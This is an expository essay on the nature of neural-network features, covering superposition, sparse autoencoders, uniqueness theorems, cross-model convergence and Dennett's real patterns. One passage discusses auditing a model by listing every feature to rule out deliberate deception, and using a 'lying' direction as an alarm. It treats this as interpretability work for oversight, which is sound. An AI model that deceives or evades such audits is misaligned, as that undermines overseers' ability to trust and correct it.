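# What a neural network feature is: realist, real-patterns and deflationary views

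## Features, directions and dictionaries

A feature is a unit researchers use to describe the internal state of a neural network. The term is central to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its inner workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers have reported features for curves in an image, the Golden Gate Bridge and the refusal of a request, but they disagree about what a feature is. Their methods also produce different lists of features from the same model, depending on settings the analyst picks, and it is an open question whether any such list could be the right one.

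### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the activation at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) examines for failures on unfamiliar input, the list has 4,096 numbers. We can picture this list as an arrow (a vector) in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a way such an arrow can point.

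The obvious units to try first are the single entries, or neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page. An observer can infer very little about what the model is reading from a high value on this second neuron. Researchers call neurons like these polysemantic.

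In some parts of a network, individual entries have even less claim to be the natural units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model starts with. One could scramble all the entries with an invertible linear map and undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and the model would behave exactly as before. The paper treats the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, the same way.

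### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, a readout of any overlapping feature picks up a little of it, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

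To show that this can happen, they trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. One network had five features and two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The network can still tell these five apart when one is active. An active feature of strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the two features further away. The output step sets negative numbers to zero, which removes the −0.81s, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31s too, but makes the recovered values less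 accurate. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) varied the number of dimensions in the same toy model. With few dimensions, some features get a proper arrow and others almost none, even when all the features are statistically alike. As dimensions are added, more features get an arrow, until every feature has one.

These experiments show that superposition is possible. The experimenters had put the features in themselves, so they could check their results against a known list, and nobody has such a list for a real language model. For large models superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next token. If the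 neuron fires in only one situation, the model's average prediction error is about 0.8 (in the usual logarithmic measure). If it fires in two, the error drops to about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the neuron that fires in two situations, even though the model isn't packing extra directions into a small space.

The broader assumption behind most of this work is the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks encode features as directions and combine them by addition. In the notation of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, slightly adapted:

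f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + … + zM(x)aM

Here x is a text and f(x) is the activation it produces. Each a is a fixed vector for one feature, and each z(x) is a number that gives the strength of that feature in the text. For any given text, most of the z's are zero.

Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis in two. *Linear representation* is the equation just given. *Linear accessibility* is the further claim that a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which the next layer can easily compute, recovers each z to within a small error. Linear accessibility requires more dimensions. If at most k of the M features are active at once and any decoding method is allowed, the number of dimensions needed grows no faster than k log(M/k). If decoding has to be linear, the number grows roughly with the square of k. Up to constants, k² log M dimensions are sufficient and (k²/log k) log(M/k) are necessary.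 Both requirements depend on M only through its logarithm, so a layer can hold a very large number of features either way, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear decoding requires. The same analysis shows that the vector that writes a feature into the activation need not resemble the vector that best reads it out, so "the direction of a feature" could refer to either one, even when there is no doubt about what the features are.

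The equation by itself is also true of every network. If z1 is the value of the first neuron and a1 is a unit vector along the first axis, and so on for every neuron, the sum equals the activation exactly, even if some neurons are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be. The hypothesis only becomes testable when it restricts the z's, for instance by requiring that they be sparse or that each track something intelligible. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which linear features are the best representation of all concepts, from a weak version that claims this only for some. They find good support for the weak version, since simple linear readouts work for many concepts and adding a direction to an activation often changes behaviour as expected. They cite two kinds of evidence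 against the strong version: features that interact nonlinearly, and features that are spread over several interacting subspaces.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

If the hypothesis is roughly right for some model, a researcher who records the model's activations still has to work out both the a's and the z's. The attempt produces a dictionary, a list of directions such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them.

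The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on activations recorded from one place in the model (8 billion activations for Bricken and colleagues). For each entry in the dictionary, the SAE's encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, adds a constant, and outputs zero unless the result is high enough. The decoder multiplies each non-zero value by that entry's direction, then adds the results and a fixed offset. An entry, together with its direction and its rule for being active, is called a *latent*. In *Gemma Scope 2*, which accompanies a large public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use this word to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the model is supposed to have.

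Training adjusts both halves to make the following sum small:

(squared distance between activation and reconstruction) + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty whose weight λ the analyst chooses. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values, while "top-k" SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k highest values.

Nothing in this sum refers to meaning. A person or another language model labels a latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such labels and scored each one by how well it predicted the latent's activity on other text. For the first five latents of one layer, the scores ran from −0.11 (for "actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (for a latent that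 mostly marks the number 5). On average, the latents still scored higher than neurons or random directions.

A small invented example shows what the two terms do. Activations have two entries, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The first latent fires on talk of agreement, the second on medicine and the third on patients consenting to treatment. The activation to be described is (3.1, 3.9).

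If the encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction, the readings are 3.1, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. If only one latent can be active, keeping the third gives the smallest error. The decoder then returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984). The two entries are off by 0.112 and −0.084, so the squared error is 0.0196, less than a thousandth of the activation's squared length. If the encoder instead turns off the third latent, say by adding −5 to its reading, and keeps the other two, the reconstruction is 3.1 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1), which is exact but needs two active latents.

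With the penalty included, the first description has a total loss of 0.0196 + λ and the second has a total loss of 2λ. The description with the lower loss is therefore "patient consent" when λ is above 0.0196 and "agreement" plus "medicine" when λ is below it. Real training balances reconstruction error against the penalty over billions of activations at once, and the directions also change during training, so no single activation determines the result. But the description still depends on λ, even when the activation stays the same.

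The analyst has two main settings to choose. *Width* is the number of latents in the dictionary. *Sparsity level* is the limit on how many can be active at once, set by a penalty or a fixed number. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B in *At the Edge of Understanding* has 65,536 latents, sixteen for every dimension of the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. For selected layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues list four widths, from about 16,000 to about a million, and three sparsity levels, with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active latents, which gives twelve combinations for the same activations. On the download page for one of these sets, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google recommends one of the two middle widths and the medium sparsity level for most tasks, and adds that the best sparsity level may vary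 with the use. This is sensible practical advice, but it leaves open whether any of the twelve is more faithful to the model than the others.

A dictionary's settings affect which features one finds. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), narrower dictionaries tend to have coarse latents that fire in many contexts, and wider ones have more specific latents. In *feature splitting*, several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one broad latent in a narrow dictionary. In *feature absorption*, a broad latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. For example, a latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short" because a latent for that word fires instead.

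### Definitions of "feature"

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature that could be used to check each dictionary. Elhage and colleagues looked for one in 2022 and ended up with three candidates, but were not confident in any of them.

Under the first definition, a feature is any function of the input. This is clear but much too broad. It includes "cat" and "car", but also "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features rather than a third one. The definition also doesn't explain why the same few properties seem to recur across networks when there are unlimited possible functions.

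The second candidate is narrower and defines a feature as a property of the input that humans can understand. This fits the examples that first got people interested in features, but it makes what counts as a feature depend on what humans can understand. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may well rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has a concept for yet, and it would be odd to conclude that the system has no feature for that structure.

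Their working definition is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This allows unfamiliar chemistry to count as a feature and presumably excludes "cat plus car". They concede that the definition is slightly circular. To tell whether a neuron is devoted to one property, we already need to know what counts as one property. The definition also refers to a network that nobody has built, and it is unclear how large that network must be. A network with a "dog" neuron might, at ten times the size, have a neuron for each breed instead, which is another case of feature splitting. The on/off neuron described above is a further reason to doubt the definition, because it suggests that language models can do better with ambiguous neurons even where superposition is impossible.

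Barez and colleagues define a feature operationally. For them, a feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface, that meets two tests: its activity predicts the presence of the concept, and changing it changes the behaviour connected with the concept. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it, so the AlphaFold case need not be a problem (although they elsewhere speak of features as corresponding to human-interpretable concepts). The great merit of this definition is that researchers can test by experiment whether a structure meets it. Meeting it does not show that a concept has only one feature, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. For example, finding a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests does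 not show that it is the only structure for refusal, or that it captures everything about how the model represents refusal.

Researchers often use the word "feature" even more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things they call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

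### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is confusing partly because people use it for two different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) separates them using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal structure that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The *content* is what that structure represents, such as a curve, a bridge or positive sentiment.

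"The consent feature" can refer to a vehicle or a content. The vehicle is something like a particular direction at a particular layer of a particular model. A researcher can measure it, delete it from an activation or add more of it, and further training might destroy it. The content is consent itself, one person giving another permission, which a contract or a scene in a novel may involve whether or not any model ever processes the text. So "this model has a consent feature" could be a claim about an internal structure or about which properties of text the model is sensitive to. Evidence for the second claim does not necessarily support the first, because a model could be sensitive to consent through a dozen scattered structures.

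Each term of the equation in the linear representation hypothesis pairs a feature of the text, z, with a part of the model, a. Garg and colleagues treat each z as a function of the text alone and state that features in this sense can exist without any language model. The three candidate definitions from 2022 likewise identify features with properties or functions of the input, though the third does so by referring to an imagined network. The operational definition of 2026 instead identifies them with structures in activation space. These definitions compete less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions.

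The distinction does not resolve the differences between dictionaries. Two analysts may agree that a model represents consent and still have dictionaries that divide its activations differently, with one latent for consent in the first and five in the second. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, although they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models suggested that features have some existence beyond any single model. Three years later, Barez and colleagues still list whether researchers should expect a unique description as an open problem.

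The question is whether there is a fact about which features a model has, beyond the facts about which descriptions of its activations work well for which purposes. On the realist view, a model has one privileged set of variables, which is correct independently of anyone's method or purpose, and dictionaries approximate it more or less closely. On the real-patterns view, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, features are regularities that really exist in the activations, but which of them count as *the* features depends on what one is trying to explain or predict. On deflationary views, talk of features is a legitimate and useful way to describe a model, but there is no further fact about which features it has.

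## The realist view: a model has one privileged set of variables

The case for realism begins with the successful experiments behind the linear representation hypothesis. These experiments don't by themselves show that a model has one privileged set of variables, because it could encode thousands of things as directions and do the rest of its computation in some other way.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

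Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak from a strong version of the feature hypothesis, much as Barez and colleagues do. The weak version covers some or many of a network's features, and the strong version covers all or nearly all of them. Smith, who was then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also considers only the weak version well supported. Finding another hundred directions adds little to the case for the strong version, because we still wouldn't know how much of the model the directions leave out.

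Much work on SAEs also makes a separate assumption, that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand without looking at the rest of the model. A model might have a direction that counts how often some internal procedure has run, like a loop counter in a program. That would be a good variable, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the text. Conversely, Smith points out in a comment under the essay that every part of a model might stand for something intelligible, but in a format more complicated than directions.

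Together, the two claims make up what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, that a model encodes everything as directions and that each direction means one thing. If this is true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings completely describes the model's variables.

### The plan to list every feature

Some researchers want such a list for safety reasons. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Ordinary testing can't provide this confidence, since a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They proposed instead to identify every feature, so that one could make statements about all of them at once. This would be a large step towards showing that the model contains no circuits of certain kinds, where a circuit is a set of connected features that carry out a computation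 together. Going through the neurons would be enough if each stood for one feature, but with superposition someone first has to find the directions that represent features. Elhage and colleagues treat listing the features and removing superposition as the same problem, because anyone with the full list of directions could unfold the activations into those of a larger network without superposition.

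An auditor might search a list of 100,000 features, find none related to deception, and conclude that the model cannot deceive. But if part of the model's computation doesn't run on directions, the list omits it and the auditor doesn't know what it does. And if a direction stands for fictional dialogue in most texts but something quite different in a few, its label may be wrong in the cases that matter to the audit. The weak hypothesis allows both problems, so a conclusion about what a model *never* does needs the strong hypothesis. The weak one would be enough for a more modest project, such as finding one direction that is active when a model lies and using it as an alarm.

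It is less clear that the auditor needs the list to be the only correct one. Someone who understood every entry of one complete dictionary, and every way the entries interact, would understand the activations even if there were many other dictionaries. But going through the entries one at a time gives much less understanding than this. In the earlier sparse autoencoder example, an auditor searching for a latent about patients' consent would find one active when the penalty was high and none when it was low. The result of the audit therefore depends partly on how the penalty is set, unless realism is true and there is a right answer about which description to check.

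### Three ways to be privileged

Realists still have to explain what would make one set of variables the right one. The right set might be the most efficient code for the activations, so that any other exact description needs more entries or uses more of them at once. It might consist of the quantities that the model's later layers use. Or it might be the set that different models learn independently.

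A variable can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. The neatest summary of a layer's activations could be in terms of topics even if the next layer responds only to grammar. A variable could also be central to one model's computation through an accident of training and appear in no other model. So a realist can't show that a model uses certain features just by finding similar ones in another model or by proving that they form an efficient code. Showing that requires intervening on the model, which raises its own problems.

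### The uniquely efficient code

The best argument for a uniquely efficient code is a theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026). In the work discussed earlier, the same researchers asked how many features a layer can hold. Here they ask whether two different dictionaries could describe the same model equally well.

They start from a postulate, which is a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. In matrix notation, the earlier equation becomes

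f(x) = Az(x)

with the M directions as the columns of A and the strengths in z(x). It has to hold for every text x. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are non-zero for any text. M is the dictionary's size and K is its *description length*. The features in this dictionary are the *atomic* features.

The dictionary also has to be well behaved. Each direction has length one, and for any list of numbers v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

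‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In words, no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. The number is 2K because the difference between two descriptions with K active features each can have up to 2K non-zero entries. If both gave the same activation, their difference would give zero, which the condition forbids unless the two descriptions are identical. Each activation therefore has only one description that uses at most K features.

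The three-latent dictionary in the earlier worked example fails this test. Its "patient consent" direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 times "agreement" plus 0.8 times "medicine", so if two latents can be active at once, the same activation can have two descriptions.

The last condition is *richness*. For every choice of K features, there must be texts in which only those features are active, and their strengths must vary enough that no finite collection of spaces with fewer than K dimensions contains all the combinations that occur. If K is 2 and "tree" and "sidewalk" always have equal strength when they occur together, all their combinations lie on one line and the condition fails.

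Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a game about building a vocabulary. Suppose that every day you see a tree by a sidewalk from your window. You might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves one word in the dictionary and one in each description compared with using "tree" and "sidewalk". But if you then see a tree on its own, you have to add the word "nosidewalk" and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Your dictionary now has two words, as many as if you had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", and you need both to describe a single tree. If you also see a sidewalk on its own, you need a third word, because strengths can't be negative and so no mixture of "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" will produce it.

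Theorem 1 generalises this. Suppose that a rival dictionary has m entries, uses at most k of them per text, and is well behaved in the same sense. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

If z is rich, then by the theorem every efficient dictionary that describes f exactly is the atomic dictionary, perhaps with its entries reordered. It follows that no exact rival has a shorter description length, and that a rival with even one entry fewer must, for some text, use at least twice as many entries as the atomic dictionary ever needs.

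The proof begins with any K atomic features, say "tree" and "sidewalk" if K is 2. The activations of texts with just these features lie in a plane. A rival describes each of these activations with one of finitely many sets of k entries. By richness, finitely many lines cannot contain all the activations, so one of these sets must be able to produce the whole plane. Since a K-dimensional space doesn't fit into one with fewer dimensions, k is at least K.

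If the rival has the same size and description length as the atomic dictionary, its K entries span exactly the tree–sidewalk plane. The plane for another pair, "tree" and "car", meets that plane only in the line along "tree". The rival's versions of the two planes therefore meet in the same line, and one of its entries must lie along it. The same argument applies to every feature, so the rival has the same directions as the atomic dictionary.

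The hard case to rule out is a smaller rival with k below 2K. Each atomic direction can be written as a combination of the rival's entries and linked to every entry it uses. Any group of up to 2K atomic directions is linearly independent, so it is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. Any group of up to K directions is linked to at most k entries, which is fewer than 2K. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts let every atomic direction be paired with a separate entry, so the rival has at least M entries. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final versions, and provide verifications in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

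For nearly every choice of atomic directions, they also show that the cost grows with the number of missing entries. In a space with d dimensions, a rival with m entries (m greater than d) has a description length of at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

With 4,096 dimensions, removing a tenth of the entries means that some text needs at least 411 active ones.

### What the theorem establishes

This is a very strong form of uniqueness, because it compares the atomic dictionary with rivals of different sizes and description lengths. But the theorem doesn't show that a larger dictionary with compound entries is less useful. Adding "sidewalktree" to a dictionary that already has "tree" and "sidewalk" would make many descriptions shorter, much as English has "kitten" as well as "young" and "cat". The well-behaved condition excludes this larger dictionary from the start, since "sidewalktree" is a combination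 of two other entries. The theorem also measures efficiency by K, the largest number of entries that any text needs. An SAE with a sparsity penalty is trained to keep the *average* number low, and on that measure a compound for a common combination could be worth having.

The theorem is conditional on the postulate. Peng and colleagues say that it doesn't prove that atomic features exist, and that one could even treat its conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. To explain why SAEs keep finding different dictionaries if only one is efficient, they offer a further result, the *recovery principle*, according to which dictionaries that are too small still recover the most common atomic features. Whether real dictionaries behave this way is an empirical question.

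The postulate also requires an exact description of every activation, and existing dictionaries are not exact. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate dictionary for each of four small language models, and these accounted for between 81% and 87% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance might be noise, atoms that the dictionaries were too small to include, or structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions. Only the last would be a problem for realism, but we can't tell which it is from reconstruction error alone.

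Richness is also a demanding assumption, because it requires that any K features could occur together without others, however odd the mixture. This is more plausible if the realist considers all possible texts, rather than only those people have actually written, because possible texts include very odd ones. But the realist must then suppose that one sparse dictionary describes all of these texts exactly, which is harder to believe the more varied they are.

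### Hierarchies of features

Richness fails outright when features form a hierarchy. If every text about dogs is also about animals, there are no texts in which "dog" is active and "animal" isn't. Peng and colleagues show what happens then. Let feature i be the parent ("animal") and j the child ("dog"). For any number λ of at least zero (unrelated to the SAE penalty),

zi ai + zj aj = (zi + λzj) ai + zj (aj − λai)

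The two sides are equal because the added terms cancel. The child's direction is aj on the left, and the right side subtracts some of the parent's direction from it and raises the parent's reading to compensate. For example, suppose a text has strength 2 for "animal" and 1 for "dog", and λ is 1. The second description then gives a reading of 3 for "animal" and 1 for "dog minus animal". Both descriptions use two entries and produce the same activation, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer either.

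What survives is the set of texts on which each feature is active. "Animal" is active on all texts about animals in both descriptions, and the child feature on all texts about dogs. (With a negative λ, the parent's reading could fall to zero on some texts about dogs, which would be feature absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child can be more strongly active than its parent.)

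This is a significant concession, because hierarchies seem to be very common. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including food and potatoes, and potatoes and hash browns, in a dictionary of 131,072 latents for one of Google's Gemini embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The theory still specifies a feature's content, meaning which texts it responds to, but it no longer singles out one direction as the vehicle. Two researchers who each add "the dog direction" to an activation could be adding different vectors, one of which also removes some "animal".

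### Do different models converge?

If models with different designs and training all ended up with the same variables, those variables would be hard to dismiss as artefacts of one model or one analyst's settings. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect this convergence. For example, the temperature of a gas summarises most of what matters about it from a distance, so we can mostly ignore the positions of its molecules. If much of the world can be summarised this way, very different learners should find the same summaries.

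In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. In their main test, they used 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found the ten closest images in an image model's activation space and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's activation space. The score was the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common, and it was higher for more capable language models.

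*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that different measures of similarity disagree. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures give larger models higher scores by chance. Wide models have more dimensions in which accidental similarities can arise. Deep models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. For 204 pairs of models, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for overlap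 between neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the overall geometry. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers and kept Huh's way of preparing the data, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

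Another problem is that the agreement may be only coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with far more images and captions to choose from. With 1,024 pairs, an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. In the larger collections, pairs of image models or pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62%. Agreement between images and text remained stable only if the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all items. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the ten nearest items being much closer in a collection of millions than in one of a thousand. This is a fair point about the measure, but it is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main conclusion that image and language models share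 broad categories and arrange the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer align better with image models, contrary to the original trend.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate agreement about which items are related from agreement about distances. They compared models' neighbours and their minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the smallest total length of links. More capable models agreed more on both, but this trend weakened as the comparison required distances to match more closely. The tree results are less independent of the neighbour results than they appear, because about 88% of the shared links in the pairs that Shi and colleagues examined join an item to its nearest neighbour.

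Even perfect agreement on all these measures would not establish that two models have the same variables, because the measures depend only on distances and similarities between activations. Rotating the whole activation space changes the coordinates but preserves these distances and similarities, so the measures cannot identify one set of directions as privileged. Two models could arrange all texts about agreement, medicine and patients' consent identically, and we would still not know whether "patient consent" is a unit in either of them.

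### Comparing features across models

More direct evidence comes from studies of *feature universality*, which compare the latents themselves. In some of these, researchers train a dictionary for each model and then look for pairs of latents that are active on the same text. According to Ognev and colleagues, studies of this kind from 2024 matched only a minority of latents. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 latents for two embedding models, one from Google and the other based on Llama. About 11,000 latents (roughly 8% of each dictionary) matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 (roughly 21%) matched at 0.5. Some of the matches are very specific, such as trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch, and are unlikely to be coincidences. The low percentages could mean that the models mostly have different features, or that neither dictionary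 includes most of the features the models share.

Ognev and colleagues tried the opposite approach and trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is supposed to be the same feature in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When the 128 active latents were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were the same in all four. They also tested adding a model later by leaving one out, training a dictionary for the other three, freezing the choice of latents and their labels, and training only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. This worked 97.9% as well on average as a dictionary made for that model alone.

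So a common vocabulary is possible, at least for small models and English web text. But the training rewarded agreement. It often made the models use the same latents, and it penalised the dictionary when one model's readings reconstructed another's activations poorly. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and regard adding new models as the better test. That test shows that the vocabulary suits a model that had no part in creating it, but not that it is the only vocabulary that would. Ognev and colleagues still had to choose the width and the number of active latents, and different choices might produce another dictionary that all four models could share equally well. The latents also seem to play only partly similar roles in different models. A score based on each latent's inputs had a correlation of 0.52 between models, and a score based on its effect on the output had a correlation of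 0.48.

### The model or the data?

If future studies find much closer agreement between models' features, the reason could be that neural networks have a natural set of variables, or that the models learned from much the same material. Koepke and colleagues attribute the broad categories that image and language models share to overlapping internet data, which they say would be expected to produce them. Agreement is also most detailed where the training material is most alike. Six language models from different families ranked the similarities between descriptions of images in the same category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Between image and language models, agreement on the ranking of all similarities reached only 51% to 58% of the level between image models. Captions omit things that images show, which could explain part of this gap, but longer captions stopped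 improving agreement after 100 to 250 words.

Shi and colleagues illustrate how data can produce agreement between learners. In a simplified mathematical model, two learners with different training objectives agree on which items are closer together and which are further apart, but not on the distances. The order is the same because both have learned the same relation in the data, which each objective stretches differently.

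A realist can reply that structure in the data is compatible with realism, because text may really consist of a fixed stock of features that any model must use to represent text efficiently. Peng and colleagues suggest something like this with their term "platonic atoms". In their notation, one model might be f = Az and another f′ = A′z, with different directions but the same z. Larger models would then share more features because they have learned more of the same stock. Peng and colleagues compare this to human languages, nearly all of which have words for "river", "five" and "to drink".

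This is probably the most attractive form of realism, but it locates the privileged variables in the text rather than in the model. The models share z, which is a function of the text alone, while each model has its own directions in A. If the hypothesis is true, there may be a fact about which *contents* a model distinguishes, and the model's own privileged variables are whatever structures carry those contents.

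It also leaves open what those contents are. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and argues that without a better account of what fixes a representation's content, the Platonic hypothesis could lead us to mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation. Suppose that, in everything two models had read, people gave consent only by signing forms. Both models might then have a latent that is active whenever someone signs a consent form, and the latents could match perfectly. Their agreement wouldn't show whether they represent consent or signatures. To find out, one would need texts in which people consent without signing or sign without consenting. To learn whether the shared latent was due to the data, one would need a model trained on such texts from the start. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Ognev and colleagues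 varied the models' own training data in this way.

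## The real-patterns view: features are real, but relative to an interest

Two good but different dictionaries for the same activations could both describe something real, whereas a realist has to say that at least one of them misses the model's real variables. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a view of the first kind about beliefs. He complained that philosophers generally saw only two options, that beliefs exist in the way viruses do or that they don't exist at all, and he proposed a milder realism.

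Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a piece of matter, but we can use it to predict how an object will move. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined but no use to anyone. He asks whether beliefs are more like the centre of gravity or the lost sock centre, and answers with a general account of what makes a pattern real.

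### Patterns and noise

Dennett's main example is a set of six pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them put ten black dots in each row, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black squares. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise at a different rate in different frames. In frame D the squares are nearly perfect, and in frame F the noise has wiped them out.

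Dennett tests whether the pattern is really there by asking how much information it takes to send a frame to someone else. The sender could list every dot, which Dennett calls the bit map. This takes 900 bits, one for each dot, and works for any picture. Or the sender could say "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". For frame D, this message is much shorter than 900 bits. For frame F, the list of exceptions is so long that the message saves nothing. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description.

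The saving depends heavily on what we want to do about the noise. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient code can list them in about 73 bits. If a quarter of them do, the list takes about 730 bits, so the whole message is less than a fifth shorter than the bit map, even though anyone can see the squares. But we often don't need the list. Dennett points out that we sometimes care about every exception, sometimes only about how much noise there is, and sometimes not about the noise at all. Frames A and C both have 25% noise, but in different places, so they count as the same picture for someone who only wants to know the pattern and the noise rate, but not for someone who wants exact copies.

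Two people can also see different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on bar code and expects to lose fairly often. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated pattern is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that his own bets are much easier to work out, so he can make more of them and get just as rich. Dennett sees no need to decide which pattern is the real one. Both predict better than chance, and whether Brown's extra accuracy is worth the effort depends on how serious mistakes are and how much calculation is practical. Scientists make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering.

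Statisticians have a standard way to express this trade, which Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, connects to Dennett's test:

total length = length of the model + length of the corrections

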